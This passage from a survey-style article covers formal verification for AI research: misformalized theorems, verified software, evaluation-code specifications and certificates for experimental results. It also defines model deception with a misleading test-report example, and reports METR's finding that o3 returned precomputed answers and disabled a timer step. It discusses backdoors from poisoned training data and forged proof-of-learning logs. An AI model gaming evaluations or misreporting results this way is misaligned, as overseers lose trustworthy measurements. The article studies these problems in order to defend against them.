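| Compare the definition with a library's | Mathlib's definition excludes 1 | Errors in the library, and concepts that the library lacks |
| Prove consequences that should follow | Unique factorization fails, because 6 = 2 × 3 = 1 × 2 × 3 | Errors that don't affect the chosen consequences; there are still infinitely many primes, for example |
| Test known cases | The definition classifies 1 as prime | Cases that nobody thinks to try |
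| Translate the statement back into prose | A careful reader notices that the prose does not exclude 1 | Errors that sound right, as this one does |
| Have several people formalize it separately | Someone else's definition excludes 1 | Mistakes that everyone takes from the same source |

It matters which part of the statement people test. The conjecture holds for 4, 6 and 8 under either definition, so someone who tested only the conjecture would find nothing wrong.

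Comparing a statement with a library works well when the library's definition is old and widely used, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator, which automates the comparison, would catch Rute's redefined plus sign. The challenge file may itself be misformalized, as Rute (2025) later warned, but it can be short enough for many people to read.

A language model that translates formal code back into prose can hide an error by relying on the names in the code. If a definition called "prime" contains a faulty condition, the model may write "prime" and leave the condition out. Replacing the names with meaningless ones first reduces this risk. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must then check the second translation as well. This is as hard as the original problem for an entire proof, but a person can do it for a statement of a few lines.

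AI systems can also review statements before anyone tries to prove them. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each formal statement with its source and either approves it or sends it back for another draft. The system then locks the approved statements so the prover can't weaken them to make them easier to prove. Locking is an easy and useful precaution, but whether the locked statements match their sources depends on the reviewer, and Meta's experience suggests that AI reviewers can approve a lot of bad statements.

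The kernel can check a proof that two independent formalizations are equivalent, but this doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Bastounis and colleagues imagine an AI system that is supposed to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but translates "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Both are theorems, so anyone can prove that each implies the other. Quanta Magazine describes the remaining human task as making sure that the Lean statement is logically equivalent to the intended one, but this condition is too weak once people know that both are true.

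Two teams can catch errors in their formal definitions by trying to prove them equivalent. For two definitions of "prime", they would have to prove that every n is prime under one definition exactly when it is prime under the other. If one definition wrongly includes 1, the proof fails at n = 1 and reveals the error. If the teams do this for every concept in a statement, the kernel can confirm that their definitions are equivalent, but both versions could still be wrong.

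### When a language model supplies the premises

Outside mathematics, fewer terms have agreed definitions, and many premises are claims about the world. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, tries to use Lean for one such problem, deciding how closely a product matches a patent. A patent claim lists features, called limitations, and the pipeline has three stages:

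1. Machine-learning models, which can include language models, split the claim into limitations and score how well passages in the product's documentation match each one.
2. A Lean program combines the scores, allowing for limitations that depend on others, and computes a weighted average called coverage.
3. The kernel checks a certificate for this computation. A separate audit confirms that the proof is complete, because Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs that the kernel treats as an axiom.

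If a simple claim has three independent limitations of equal weight, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, coverage is 70%. If the model misread the documentation and the last score should have been 0.9, the right coverage is 90%. The kernel still accepts the certificate for 70% because the arithmetic is correct. Koomullil acknowledges this and compares the system to a verified calculator, whose user is responsible for the numbers entered.

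High coverage also doesn't establish infringement. A product infringes a patent claim only if it satisfies every limitation. If a claim has 15 independent limitations of equal weight and the product fully matches 14 of them, coverage is about 93%, but the product doesn't literally infringe. A lawyer who read "93%, formally verified" as a verdict on infringement would be badly misled.

Koomullil fully verified only the core coverage calculation. The other analyses, such as how much the result depends on the interpretation of a term, rely partly on informal proof sketches. The pipeline's one case study used an invented claim about a memory module, which no court had decided, so nobody knows yet whether its scores agree with court decisions. Separating the checked steps from the unchecked ones is still worthwhile, because an opponent then knows where to look for mistakes.

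### Formalizing "this model does not deceive its users"

A claim about an AI system's honesty is harder still. A first attempt might be:

For every user u, conversation h and claim φ, if the model M asserts φ to u in h, then M believes φ.

A rule that a model must never assert what it doesn't believe forbids lies, but it also forbids fiction, since a model playing a villain at the user's request asserts many things it doesn't believe. The rule also permits misleading truths. Suppose a program fails three of ten tests. If the user asks how the testing went and the model replies only that seven tests passed, the reply is true, but the user may conclude that nothing failed.

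A better attempt says that there is no user u, conversation h and claim φ for which all of these hold:

- φ is false.
- M believes that φ is false.
- M's words cause u to believe φ.
- M intends u to believe φ.

With "no tests failed" as φ, this version covers the misleading reply. It also allows the villain's lines, because the user doesn't come to believe them. But a kernel can't check anything against this version until someone defines its terms, and every obvious definition has counterexamples.

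| Term | A possible definition | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| M | A fixed file of model weights | The same weights behave differently under new instructions from the company that deploys them |
| u | Whoever types the messages | Someone else reads an email that the model wrote |
| h | Every possible text up to a certain length | One string of gibberish that no user would type makes the claim false |
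| φ is false | φ contradicts a reference database | The database is out of date |
| M believes that φ is false | M says so in a separate conversation | M tells the same lie in both conversations |
| u believes φ | u says so when asked | u agrees out of politeness |
| cause | Without M's words, u would not believe φ | Another source would have misled u anyway |
| M intends | M would have written something else if it had expected u not to believe φ | Training rewarded misleading phrases, and M uses them without predicting what u will believe |

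Some of these definitions would make the theorem too easy to prove. If a model refuses to give its opinion in the separate conversation, it never "believes" that any claim is false, so the second condition never holds and the theorem is true no matter what the model tells its users. A kernel would accept the proof for the same reason it accepts revenue − cost ≥ 0.

Even with better definitions, logic alone could not prove the claim, because a proof would also need premises about what people believe after reading a reply. Researchers could instead choose a narrower claim, such as "whenever the model reports that all tests passed, the log contains no failures". Its terms are clear, and a program can check it for any given set of conversations. But it covers only one way of deceiving people, and a researcher who presents it as evidence of general honesty has to justify that inference separately,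 because the kernel cannot check it.

### What would show that such statements are reliable

Researchers who study deception have no definition with a history like that of Mathlib's zeta function, so they would have to build up evidence in other ways.

Researchers could start by having several teams independently formalize the same claims from AI papers, then apply their definitions to new cases, including lies, honest mistakes, jokes and misleading truths. If the teams' definitions classify these cases differently, the original claim was too vague to certify. This would be useful to learn even if nobody wrote a proof.

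Researchers also need to know how many wrong statements are approved. They could alter some correct statements, for example by dropping a condition or replacing integers with natural numbers, and count how many of the changes each checking method detects. To be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approved statements are wrong, experts would have to thoroughly re-examine 300 random ones and find no errors.

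For a term like "deceive", a definition also has to predict what happens outside the test. Researchers could measure whether models that count as non-deceptive under the formal definition mislead fewer people in later use than models that don't. If there is no difference, the definition is not measuring deception, even if many teams agreed on it.

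## Verified research software and evaluation code

Researchers can define what a program should compute much more precisely than they can define deception, so software is a better candidate for certificates than honesty. In 2026, AI systems began to produce verified programs large enough to be useful. When people tested such programs, most of the bugs they found were outside the parts that the proofs covered.

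### A compression library by ten AI agents

zlib is a widely used C library that compresses data. By April 2026, ten AI agents working on their own had built a version in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved theorems about it. The main theorem, which de Moura presented in *Lean* (2026), covers every compression level and any data smaller than about a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

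A program with this property can't lose or corrupt data when compressing and then decompressing it. But a compressor that returns its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, while users often open files from strangers.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes having Claude attack the lean-zip library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because he thought Claude might give up if it knew the code was verified. Claude then used 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs to check for crashes. They ran lean-zip almost 106 million times in about 19 hours. Claude found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it found two bugs.

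One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's size. A tiny archive with an enormous recorded size could therefore crash the program. The agents had proved nothing about this part, so Gopinathan attributes the bug to a missing specification.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the requested size when it reserves memory for certain arrays. If the request is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the runtime reserves far less memory than the program expects. With 8 bits, where the largest number is 255, a request for 240 bytes would become 240 + 24 − 256 = 8. The proofs about lean-zip can't rule out this bug, because the runtime is part of their trusted base.

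The proofs don't fully explain the absence of memory errors. Lean's own rules prevent most such errors even in unproved code, and the archive reader's own code had none, although the agents had proved nothing about it. Claude's tools mainly checked for memory errors and crashes, so they were not well suited to testing whether data comes back intact.

### Proofs that a program does not crash

In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied proofs to existing software on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

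These libraries already had fuzz tests. Each test passes a string of bytes to one entry point, a place where other programs can call the library, and fails if the program crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems of roughly this form:

for every input of at most N bytes, the program does not crash

A proof covers all of the more than 10^240 possible strings of 100 bytes, which are too many for any fuzzer to try. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000, according to the Ukrainian news report РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Like Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the fuzz tests were independent of the proofs, but someone still has to confirm that Claude translated the tests correctly.

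The proofs also depend on a model of the machine. They cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all libraries built into one file, in a simulated Linux environment. Nagashima notes that Anthropic itself lists among the limitations whether the specifications and machine models are adequate. Because the proofs are about machine code, the compiler no longer has to be trusted. But most researchers use other processors, so they would run a different compiled version, to which the proofs do not strictly apply.

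The work exposed bugs that fuzzers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude also repaired bugs and proved theorems about the new versions. This is some evidence against De Millo and colleagues' expectation that constant changes would make verification impractical.

For research software, however, the absence of crashes is a weak guarantee. A program can run without crashing and still report the median where the paper describes a mean, or return zero for every input.

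### Bugs at the edges of a proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several computers and has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

| Component | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
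| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Connecting code | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a single read would return a client's whole request |

The connecting code links the verified part to the network and disk. Its bugs came from false assumptions, such as Chapar's assumption that the network never loses or duplicates a message. In Verdi, a client could include a line break in text, and the server would treat the rest as a new command.

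Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, which is impressive because they spent more than eight months on the study and specifically searched for them. The faulty components usually had only a few hundred lines, so developers know where to concentrate their testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this testing, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The study did not cover bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the table does not show how reliable those are.

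A dispute in 2026 over libcrux, a cryptographic library, was about proofs that nobody had checked. In February, Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, wrote that it knew of no bugs in the verified code. Another company replied with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes three faults:

- A formula in the specification rounds incorrectly. To round a quotient to the nearest whole number, you add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. The specification instead adds 1,664, which is right for a neighbouring formula with a different divisor. With a divisor of 2, the formula should turn 0 into 0, but it gives 832.
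- The specification for encryption omits a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial, and so adds numbers that don't belong together.
- A lemma claims that certain 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

The actual program handles the rounding and the conversion correctly, so those two faults did not give users wrong results. They survived because the project's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant files without checking their proofs. The lemma survived the same way, even though the documentation listed its file as fully verified.

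Symbolic Software claims that even complete proofs would only have shown that the program agrees with a wrong specification. This seems mistaken for the rounding formula, because the program and the specification give different answers. No valid proof could show that they agree, and anyone who had run a sound checker would have found the fault. The case therefore supports running the checker more than it counts against verification. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, and says Cryspen had accused it of acting in bad faith over earlier bug reports, but anyone can confirm that 4,095 does not fit into one bit.

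### How much code AI can verify

Benchmarks for verified code measure how often AI can write a program together with its proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications, mostly for short programming exercises, and asked for programs that provably meet those specifications.

| Language | Specifications | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
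| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The tasks differ between the languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The highest success rate also comes with a larger trusted base, because Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver that users have to trust, while Lean requires a proof that its small kernel can check.

VERINA (Ye and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks, scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In its first results, with one attempt at each task, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51%, but a successful proof for only about 4%. These figures are a baseline, since the models behind the no-crash proofs are much stronger.

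Several companies now train AI systems to verify software in Lean. Cade Metz of The New York Times reports that this is harder than training them for mathematics, partly because someone must first specify how an application should behave. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much this specification matters. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 programs with 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. When the model tried to prove the code correct in informal prose, it found eight of the bugs, and it found all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule for each bug. Supplying the rules also improved ordinary code review, from 11 bugs found to 20. Some of this improvement must come from the hint about where to look, but the model clearly reasoned much better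 when it knew what the code was supposed to do.

Size is another obstacle. Verification tools usually break a program and its specification into many smaller statements to prove, but according to a June talk on Lean (2026), this approach had not yet scaled in proof assistants. The 600,000-line proofs from October suggest that AI can partly overcome this problem by writing very long proofs.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports on a more varied project. In five weeks, he directed a small group of AI agents that produced a verified compiler, a program that manages several tasks at once, and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. He reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but his log contains more than 250 other mistakes, including claims with the wrong scope and badly typed statements. The proofs also covered only part of the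 hardware. Of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the first submitted design, 288 came from descriptions that Lean's kernel had checked, and agents wrote the code for the rest. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so other researchers may not work as quickly.

To help people who have to read specifications, his method has the agents supply a simpler statement along with a proof that the full specification implies it. Someone who reads only the simpler statement may miss part of what the agents proved, but everything in it follows from what they proved.

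When a developer translates a program or makes it faster, the old version can serve as the specification, since the new one should do the same thing. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses this idea for translation from Rocq to Lean. People write one generator, which produces a specification for each new task. Theorem claims a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. Research teams could use the same approach when they rewrite a slow but trusted program.

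Exploratory scripts are poor candidates for verification. A researcher may not know what a script should compute until they have seen its first results, and may delete it the next day. Shared libraries and evaluation code are much better candidates because they change more slowly and many results depend on them.

### Gradients, rounding and GPU programs

Bugs in machine learning code are easy to miss because a model often still learns when its training code is faulty. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and random noise z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss, which here is the average of (w + z)², or w² + 1. The adjustment depends on the gradient of the loss, 2w. A program can estimate this gradient from one random z as 2(w + z), which equals 2w on average.

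If the programmer forgets the 2, the program uses w + z, which averages w. With a small enough step size, the loss still falls, but more slowly, so a test that checks for a falling loss will pass. An attempt to prove that the estimate averages 2w for every w would fail.

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) present Certigrad, a system that computes gradients for models that combine calculation with random choices. They proved a general theorem in Lean that its estimates average out to the true gradient. They used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate similar data, and found performance comparable to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The theorem does not guarantee that training will succeed. It also applies to real numbers, whereas the running program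 uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and relies on unverified code for basic arithmetic.

This gap can matter even in a simple calculation. The variance of 10,000 and 10,002 is 1. One formula for variance averages the squared distances from the mean. Another takes the mean of the squares and subtracts the square of the mean:

100,020,002 − 100,020,001 = 1

The formulas are equivalent for real numbers. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 8 apart, so both terms of the subtraction round to 100,020,000 and the result is 0. If the program then divides by the variance, it divides by zero.

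TorchLean (George and colleagues, 2026) gives a neural network one definition in Lean that is used both to run the network and to prove things about it. It also includes an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic, so proofs can take rounding into account. Someone who runs the same network on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, still needs evidence that the GPU's rounding and order of operations match this model of arithmetic.

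AI systems now write and optimize GPU programs, which are called kernels but are unrelated to the kernels of proof assistants. An equivalence checker can compare a fast GPU program with a slower reference version by running both on symbols instead of numbers and checking that the resulting expressions are equal. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Dubey et al., 2025) presents one such checker, VOLTA, which can handle matrix multiplication and attention, a central operation in language models. A checker that treats numbers as exact would accept either variance formula as a replacement for the other, so researchers who rely on one also need a bound on the rounding error, or at least tests with difficult numbers.

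Verified mathematics can also differ from the program that people run. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype for proving which language model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code. Its developers don't promise that all three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). People can look for such differences by testing. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a contest in which participants score points by finding cases where a Lean description of the programming language Solidity differs from the compiler. A similar contest could compare TorchLean's definitions with PyTorch, the library that many researchers use.

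### A specification for evaluation code

Evaluation code, the software that runs a model or method on a test and computes its score, is a good candidate for proof. It is often short, many results depend on it, and the AI system being tested may try to cheat. Suppose a test consists of questions x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, which are the answers that count as correct, and f is the program under evaluation. A specification might require the following:

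1. The reported score equals (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where 1[…] is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
2. No test item occurs in the training set.
3. The evaluated program cannot alter the labels, the timer or the score.

The score formula is the easiest part to prove correct. The evaluation code goes through the n questions and keeps a count c of correct answers. The proof shows that after k questions, c is the number of matches among the first k. This is true at the start, when both are 0, and stays true after each question because the code adds 1 exactly when the answer matches. After the last question, the code reports c/n.

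Such a proof excludes some realistic mistakes. Suppose the code silently drops 10 of 100 questions because the model ran out of time, and the model answers 80 of the other 90 correctly. The code reports 89% instead of 80%, so it does not meet the specification. The proof can also exclude rounding errors if it covers the actual number format. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A count of correct answers kept in this format would stop at 2,048, so a model that answered all 10,000 questions correctly would score about 20%. Storing the count as an integer avoids this.

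The formula assumes that every label is correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 97%. The formula also doesn't define a match. If the code compares text, it marks "1/2" wrong when the label is "0.5". A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so f(xᵢ) may have no fixed value, and the specification should refer to a recorded answer. We need statistics to judge how well the score predicts performance on other questions.

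A program can show that no test item occurs in the training set by computing a digital fingerprint of every item in both sets and looking for matches. Identical items always have identical fingerprints, so if none match, the sets share no items. Two different items could have the same fingerprint by chance, but that would only cause a false alarm. Developers could prove the comparison program correct once, and anyone with access to both sets could run it. For a language model, the program would also have to search inside long documents, since a test question may be a single paragraph on a web page.

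This check would miss near-duplicates. Adding a comma to a question changes its fingerprint, as does translating or paraphrasing it. A stricter rule could require a minimum number of different words, but a good paraphrase might satisfy that too. The proof also assumes that the training set is complete. If a team started from an existing model, the training set has to include everything that model was trained on.

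Anthropic tested whether models remembered 21 known bugs by asking about them without showing the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. In code review, Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model had recalled (56%) and ten of the other 12 (83%). Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the nine bugs may have been harder to find.

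To prove that the evaluated program cannot tamper with the test, developers need a model of the computer. They divide its memory into a protected part, which holds the labels, timer and score, and a part that the program may use. They then prove that every operation available to the program leaves the protected part unchanged, so no sequence of these operations can change it. The proof doesn't depend on what the program does, so it also covers future AI systems.

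A verified operating system could provide much of this protection. seL4 is the core of such a system, and its proofs cover the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists their assumptions, which include the correctness of the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved. This is a demanding assumption for machine learning because GPUs have such access, so developers would have to verify the software that controls the GPU before relying on seL4's guarantee.

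The rule against tampering also has a gap, because a program can score 100% by reading the labels without altering them. In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported a similar case in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to write a fast program, instead found and returned the correct answer that the evaluation code had already computed. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish. The specification should therefore forbid the program to read the labels or any reference answers, and require the timer to include all the work.

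The program's answers must also pass from its own part of memory to the scoring code. Verdi's server parsed part of a client's text as a command, and carelessly written evaluation code could likewise parse part of an answer as an extra result. Developers can prevent this by proving that the code treats every possible answer purely as data.

Evaluation code could meet this whole specification and still measure the wrong skill. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice medical test is the longest one 70% of the time. A program that always picks the longest option would score 70% without any medical knowledge. Researchers could detect this flaw by running such a program, or by rewriting the options to be equally long and seeing whether a model's score falls.

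## What can serve as a certificate for an experimental result

Suppose researchers prove their evaluation code correct and then report that a model scored 80%. The proof doesn't show that they ran the code on that model. The reported score is an experimental claim, meaning its truth depends on what happened when somebody ran or measured something. Some experimental claims can have certificates that leave readers almost nothing to take on trust, while others have no certificate that a small program could check.

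| Claim | What can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A search of all numbers up to a limit found nothing | A proof that a kernel checks | Larger numbers |
| This model scored 80% on this test | The weights, the test and a rerun | Whether the test measures the right skill |
| This model would score about 80% on new questions | The score and a statistical bound | Whether the new questions resemble the test |
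| This model came from this data and this recipe | A replay of the training, or a cryptographic proof of it | Whether the trainer hid other runs |
| Method A beats method B | New training runs of both | Whether the researchers tuned B as carefully as A |
| No better method exists | Usually nothing short | Every method that nobody has tried |

### A search that a kernel can repeat

A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice. For example, 8 and 9 are powerful, since they equal 2³ and 3². The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is that no three consecutive whole numbers are all powerful. A computer search up to 10^22 has found no such triple, but anyone who relies on it has to trust a program that its author never documented.

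Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, replaced this trust with a Lean proof for a smaller range. The proof works as follows:

1. If a triple began with an even number, its first and last members would both be even, and one of them would be divisible by 2 but not by 4. That number would not be powerful, so the triple must begin with an odd number. It is therefore enough to find pairs of odd powerful numbers that are two apart.
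2. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³. A program can use this to list the roughly eight million odd powerful numbers below 10^14 without testing all the others.
3. The range is too large for the kernel to handle at once, because a single check already ran into memory trouble at 10^9. Mian and Siddique divided it into 3,204 intervals. Each interval has a certificate, an equation stating how many numbers the list contains and which of them are two apart. The kernel confirms the equation by computing the list itself.
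4. Only seven pairs turn up. In each case, some prime divides the number in the middle exactly once. For example, 25 and 27 are powerful, but 26 is 2 × 13.

Another 320 certificates belong to a separate theorem for numbers below 10^12, which brings the total to 3,524. The kernel took about 46 hours of processor time to check them all. A separate Python program had calculated the expected values, so each certificate also confirms that the two implementations agree.

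Cole's certificate let others check the result of years of searching with one multiplication. Here the kernel has to repeat the search, and it is so slow that the uncertified search reached numbers 100 million times larger than the certified one did. The certificates save no work, but they remove the need to trust the search program.

Most machine learning experiments are far too big for this. Scoring a model with a billion parameters on a large test takes about 10^16 operations. A kernel that managed a million operations per second would need more than 300 years.

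### Recomputing a score

By a common rule of thumb, a language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much as processing the token. Suppose a model has 10^9 parameters, its developers train it on 2 × 10^10 tokens, and the test consists of 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each:

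training: 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

scoring: 2 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^6 = 10^16 operations

A chip that sustains 10^14 operations per second would train this model in 14 days and score it in 100 seconds. Anyone who has the weights, the test and the evaluation code can therefore check the score with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train the model.

The second score may not match the first exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the same model can give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the software and prompts are the same and random sampling is turned off. Outputs can also change with the number of GPUs and the number of requests they process together. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in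 which such changes moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A checker that requires the same score would therefore reject many honest reports, but allowing a nine-point difference would let many false ones through. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing every recorded answer along with the exact hardware and settings.

A rerun is impossible for outsiders if the developer keeps the weights secret. The developer can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. To build one, cryptographers translate the claim into polynomials. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives a simple translation in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "x = y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The claim "x = 3,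 and y is 0 or 1" thus becomes

(x − 3)² + y²(y − 1)² = 0

A computation can be encoded as polynomials, which the checker can compare at a random point instead of repeating the whole computation. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so the chance that they agree at a point chosen at random from p possibilities is at most d/p. With d = 10^9 and p = 10^76, this is 10^−67. The developer must first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the polynomials without revealing them, so that nobody can change them after seeing the random point. A kernel should never accept a false claim, but this checker has a tiny chance of accepting one, and it relies on nobody being able to break the cryptography.

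*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a proof for a language model's score. An auditor chooses the scoring rule and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test data only after that, so the developer can't adapt the model to it. The developer runs the model and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor can check in less than half a second.

Producing the proof is slow. Liang and colleagues estimate that it takes 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, the test of five million tokens would take between four and a half and seven days instead of 100 seconds. They reached their estimates by adding up the times for individual operations on synthetic data, and have not reported a complete proof for a real model. The proof would also apply to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, which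 could score slightly differently from the version that people use.

### What the score implies about new questions

A confirmed score is a fact about one test, but researchers usually want to know how the model would do on other questions. Hoeffding's inequality provides a bound if the test questions are independent random draws from the questions of interest. Let p be the model's accuracy on all such questions and p̂ its accuracy on n test questions. Then

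P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With n = 10,000, the right side equals 5% when

ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

If the model scored 80%, its true accuracy is between 78.6% and 81.4% with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on how the model works or was trained, so it holds even for a model that an AI system built in secret.

The uncertainty is larger if researchers tested 1,000 candidates on the same questions and reported the best. With so many candidates, one of them may have done well by luck. The chance that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single candidate, so the bound becomes

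ε = √(ln 40,000 / 20,000) ≈ 0.023

An increase from 1.4 to 2.3 points is small for 1,000 attempts, but this calculation assumes that the researchers chose all the candidates before they saw any scores. An AI research system will normally look at each score and use it to design the next candidate. A test with 10,000 questions has 10,001 possible scores, so the first 999 scores could lead to up to 10,001^999 different final candidates. A bound that covers them all has an ε of about 0.68, or 68 points, which is too large to give a useful guarantee, although real searches seldom overfit this badly.

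Testing the winner on 10,000 questions that the search has never used brings the uncertainty back to 1.4 points. The auditor in the scheme by Liang and colleagues achieves the same thing by choosing the test data after the developer has committed to the model. But no calculation can show that the questions people ask next year will resemble the ones on the test.

### Rerunning the winner of a search

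"Method A beats method B" is a claim about training methods, and one score for each isn't enough to establish it, because two runs of the same method can produce noticeably different models even if they differ only in how the hardware rounds numbers. Checking the claim therefore requires new training runs of both methods.

Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With five runs of each method, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.5 points, so a true advantage of one point could easily go unnoticed. With 20 runs of each, the interval narrows to about ±0.6 points. For the model with a billion parameters, those 40 runs take

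40 × 1.2 × 10^20 = 4.8 × 10^21 operations

Verifying the method this way takes a lot of compute, but finding it may have taken much more. If an AI system tried 1,000 methods with one full training run each, it used 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Verifying the best one takes 4% of that. As with Cole's factors, nobody has to know how the AI system found the method or look at the other 999. The new runs also correct for luck, because they don't reuse the score that made the best method stand out.

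Checking loses its advantage over searching if the search used small models. A run with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the compute, so 1,000 such runs take 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Confirming the result with 40 full-size runs would then take four times as many operations as the whole search. Many researchers would settle for a rerun at the small size, which leaves open whether the result holds at full size.

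Comparing two finished models takes much less work. *Refereed Learning* (2025) includes a protocol in which a verifier asks both models the same sample of questions. If the models disagree on only 200 of 10,000 questions, only those 200 can affect which one scores higher, so people need correct labels only for those.

### Proof-of-learning

If researchers could prove that their training runs took place as reported, nobody would need to repeat them. Such a proof would also help with safety, because someone who tampers with the training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input that tests may never include.

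Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a detailed log. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data each step used and with what settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result W′ with the next set in the log, W. The verifier accepts this part of the log if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

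The tolerance δ allows for small differences between machines. To save work, the verifier repeats only the parts of training where the weights changed most. This assumes that honest training proceeds in small steps, while a forged log requires big jumps. Suppose training passes over the data ten times with 1,000 steps each, the trainer saves the weights every ten steps, and the verifier checks the five largest changes in each pass. The verifier then repeats 500 of the 10,000 steps. If the model has a billion parameters stored in four bytes each, the log takes up about 4 terabytes.

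Jia and colleagues argued, wrongly, that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. After other researchers had published a counterexample, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, largely the same group, presented forgeries that took less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. One weakness is the tolerance, which leaves room for steps that never happened. Another is that a forger can influence which parts of the log are selected for checking. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists the method's security and the resources it needs for large models as unsolved problems.

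The log is useful when the trainer is honest but may have made a mistake, such as training on the wrong version of a dataset. It is poor evidence when the trainer is an AI system or a company with a reason to cheat.

### Getting the same bits on different machines

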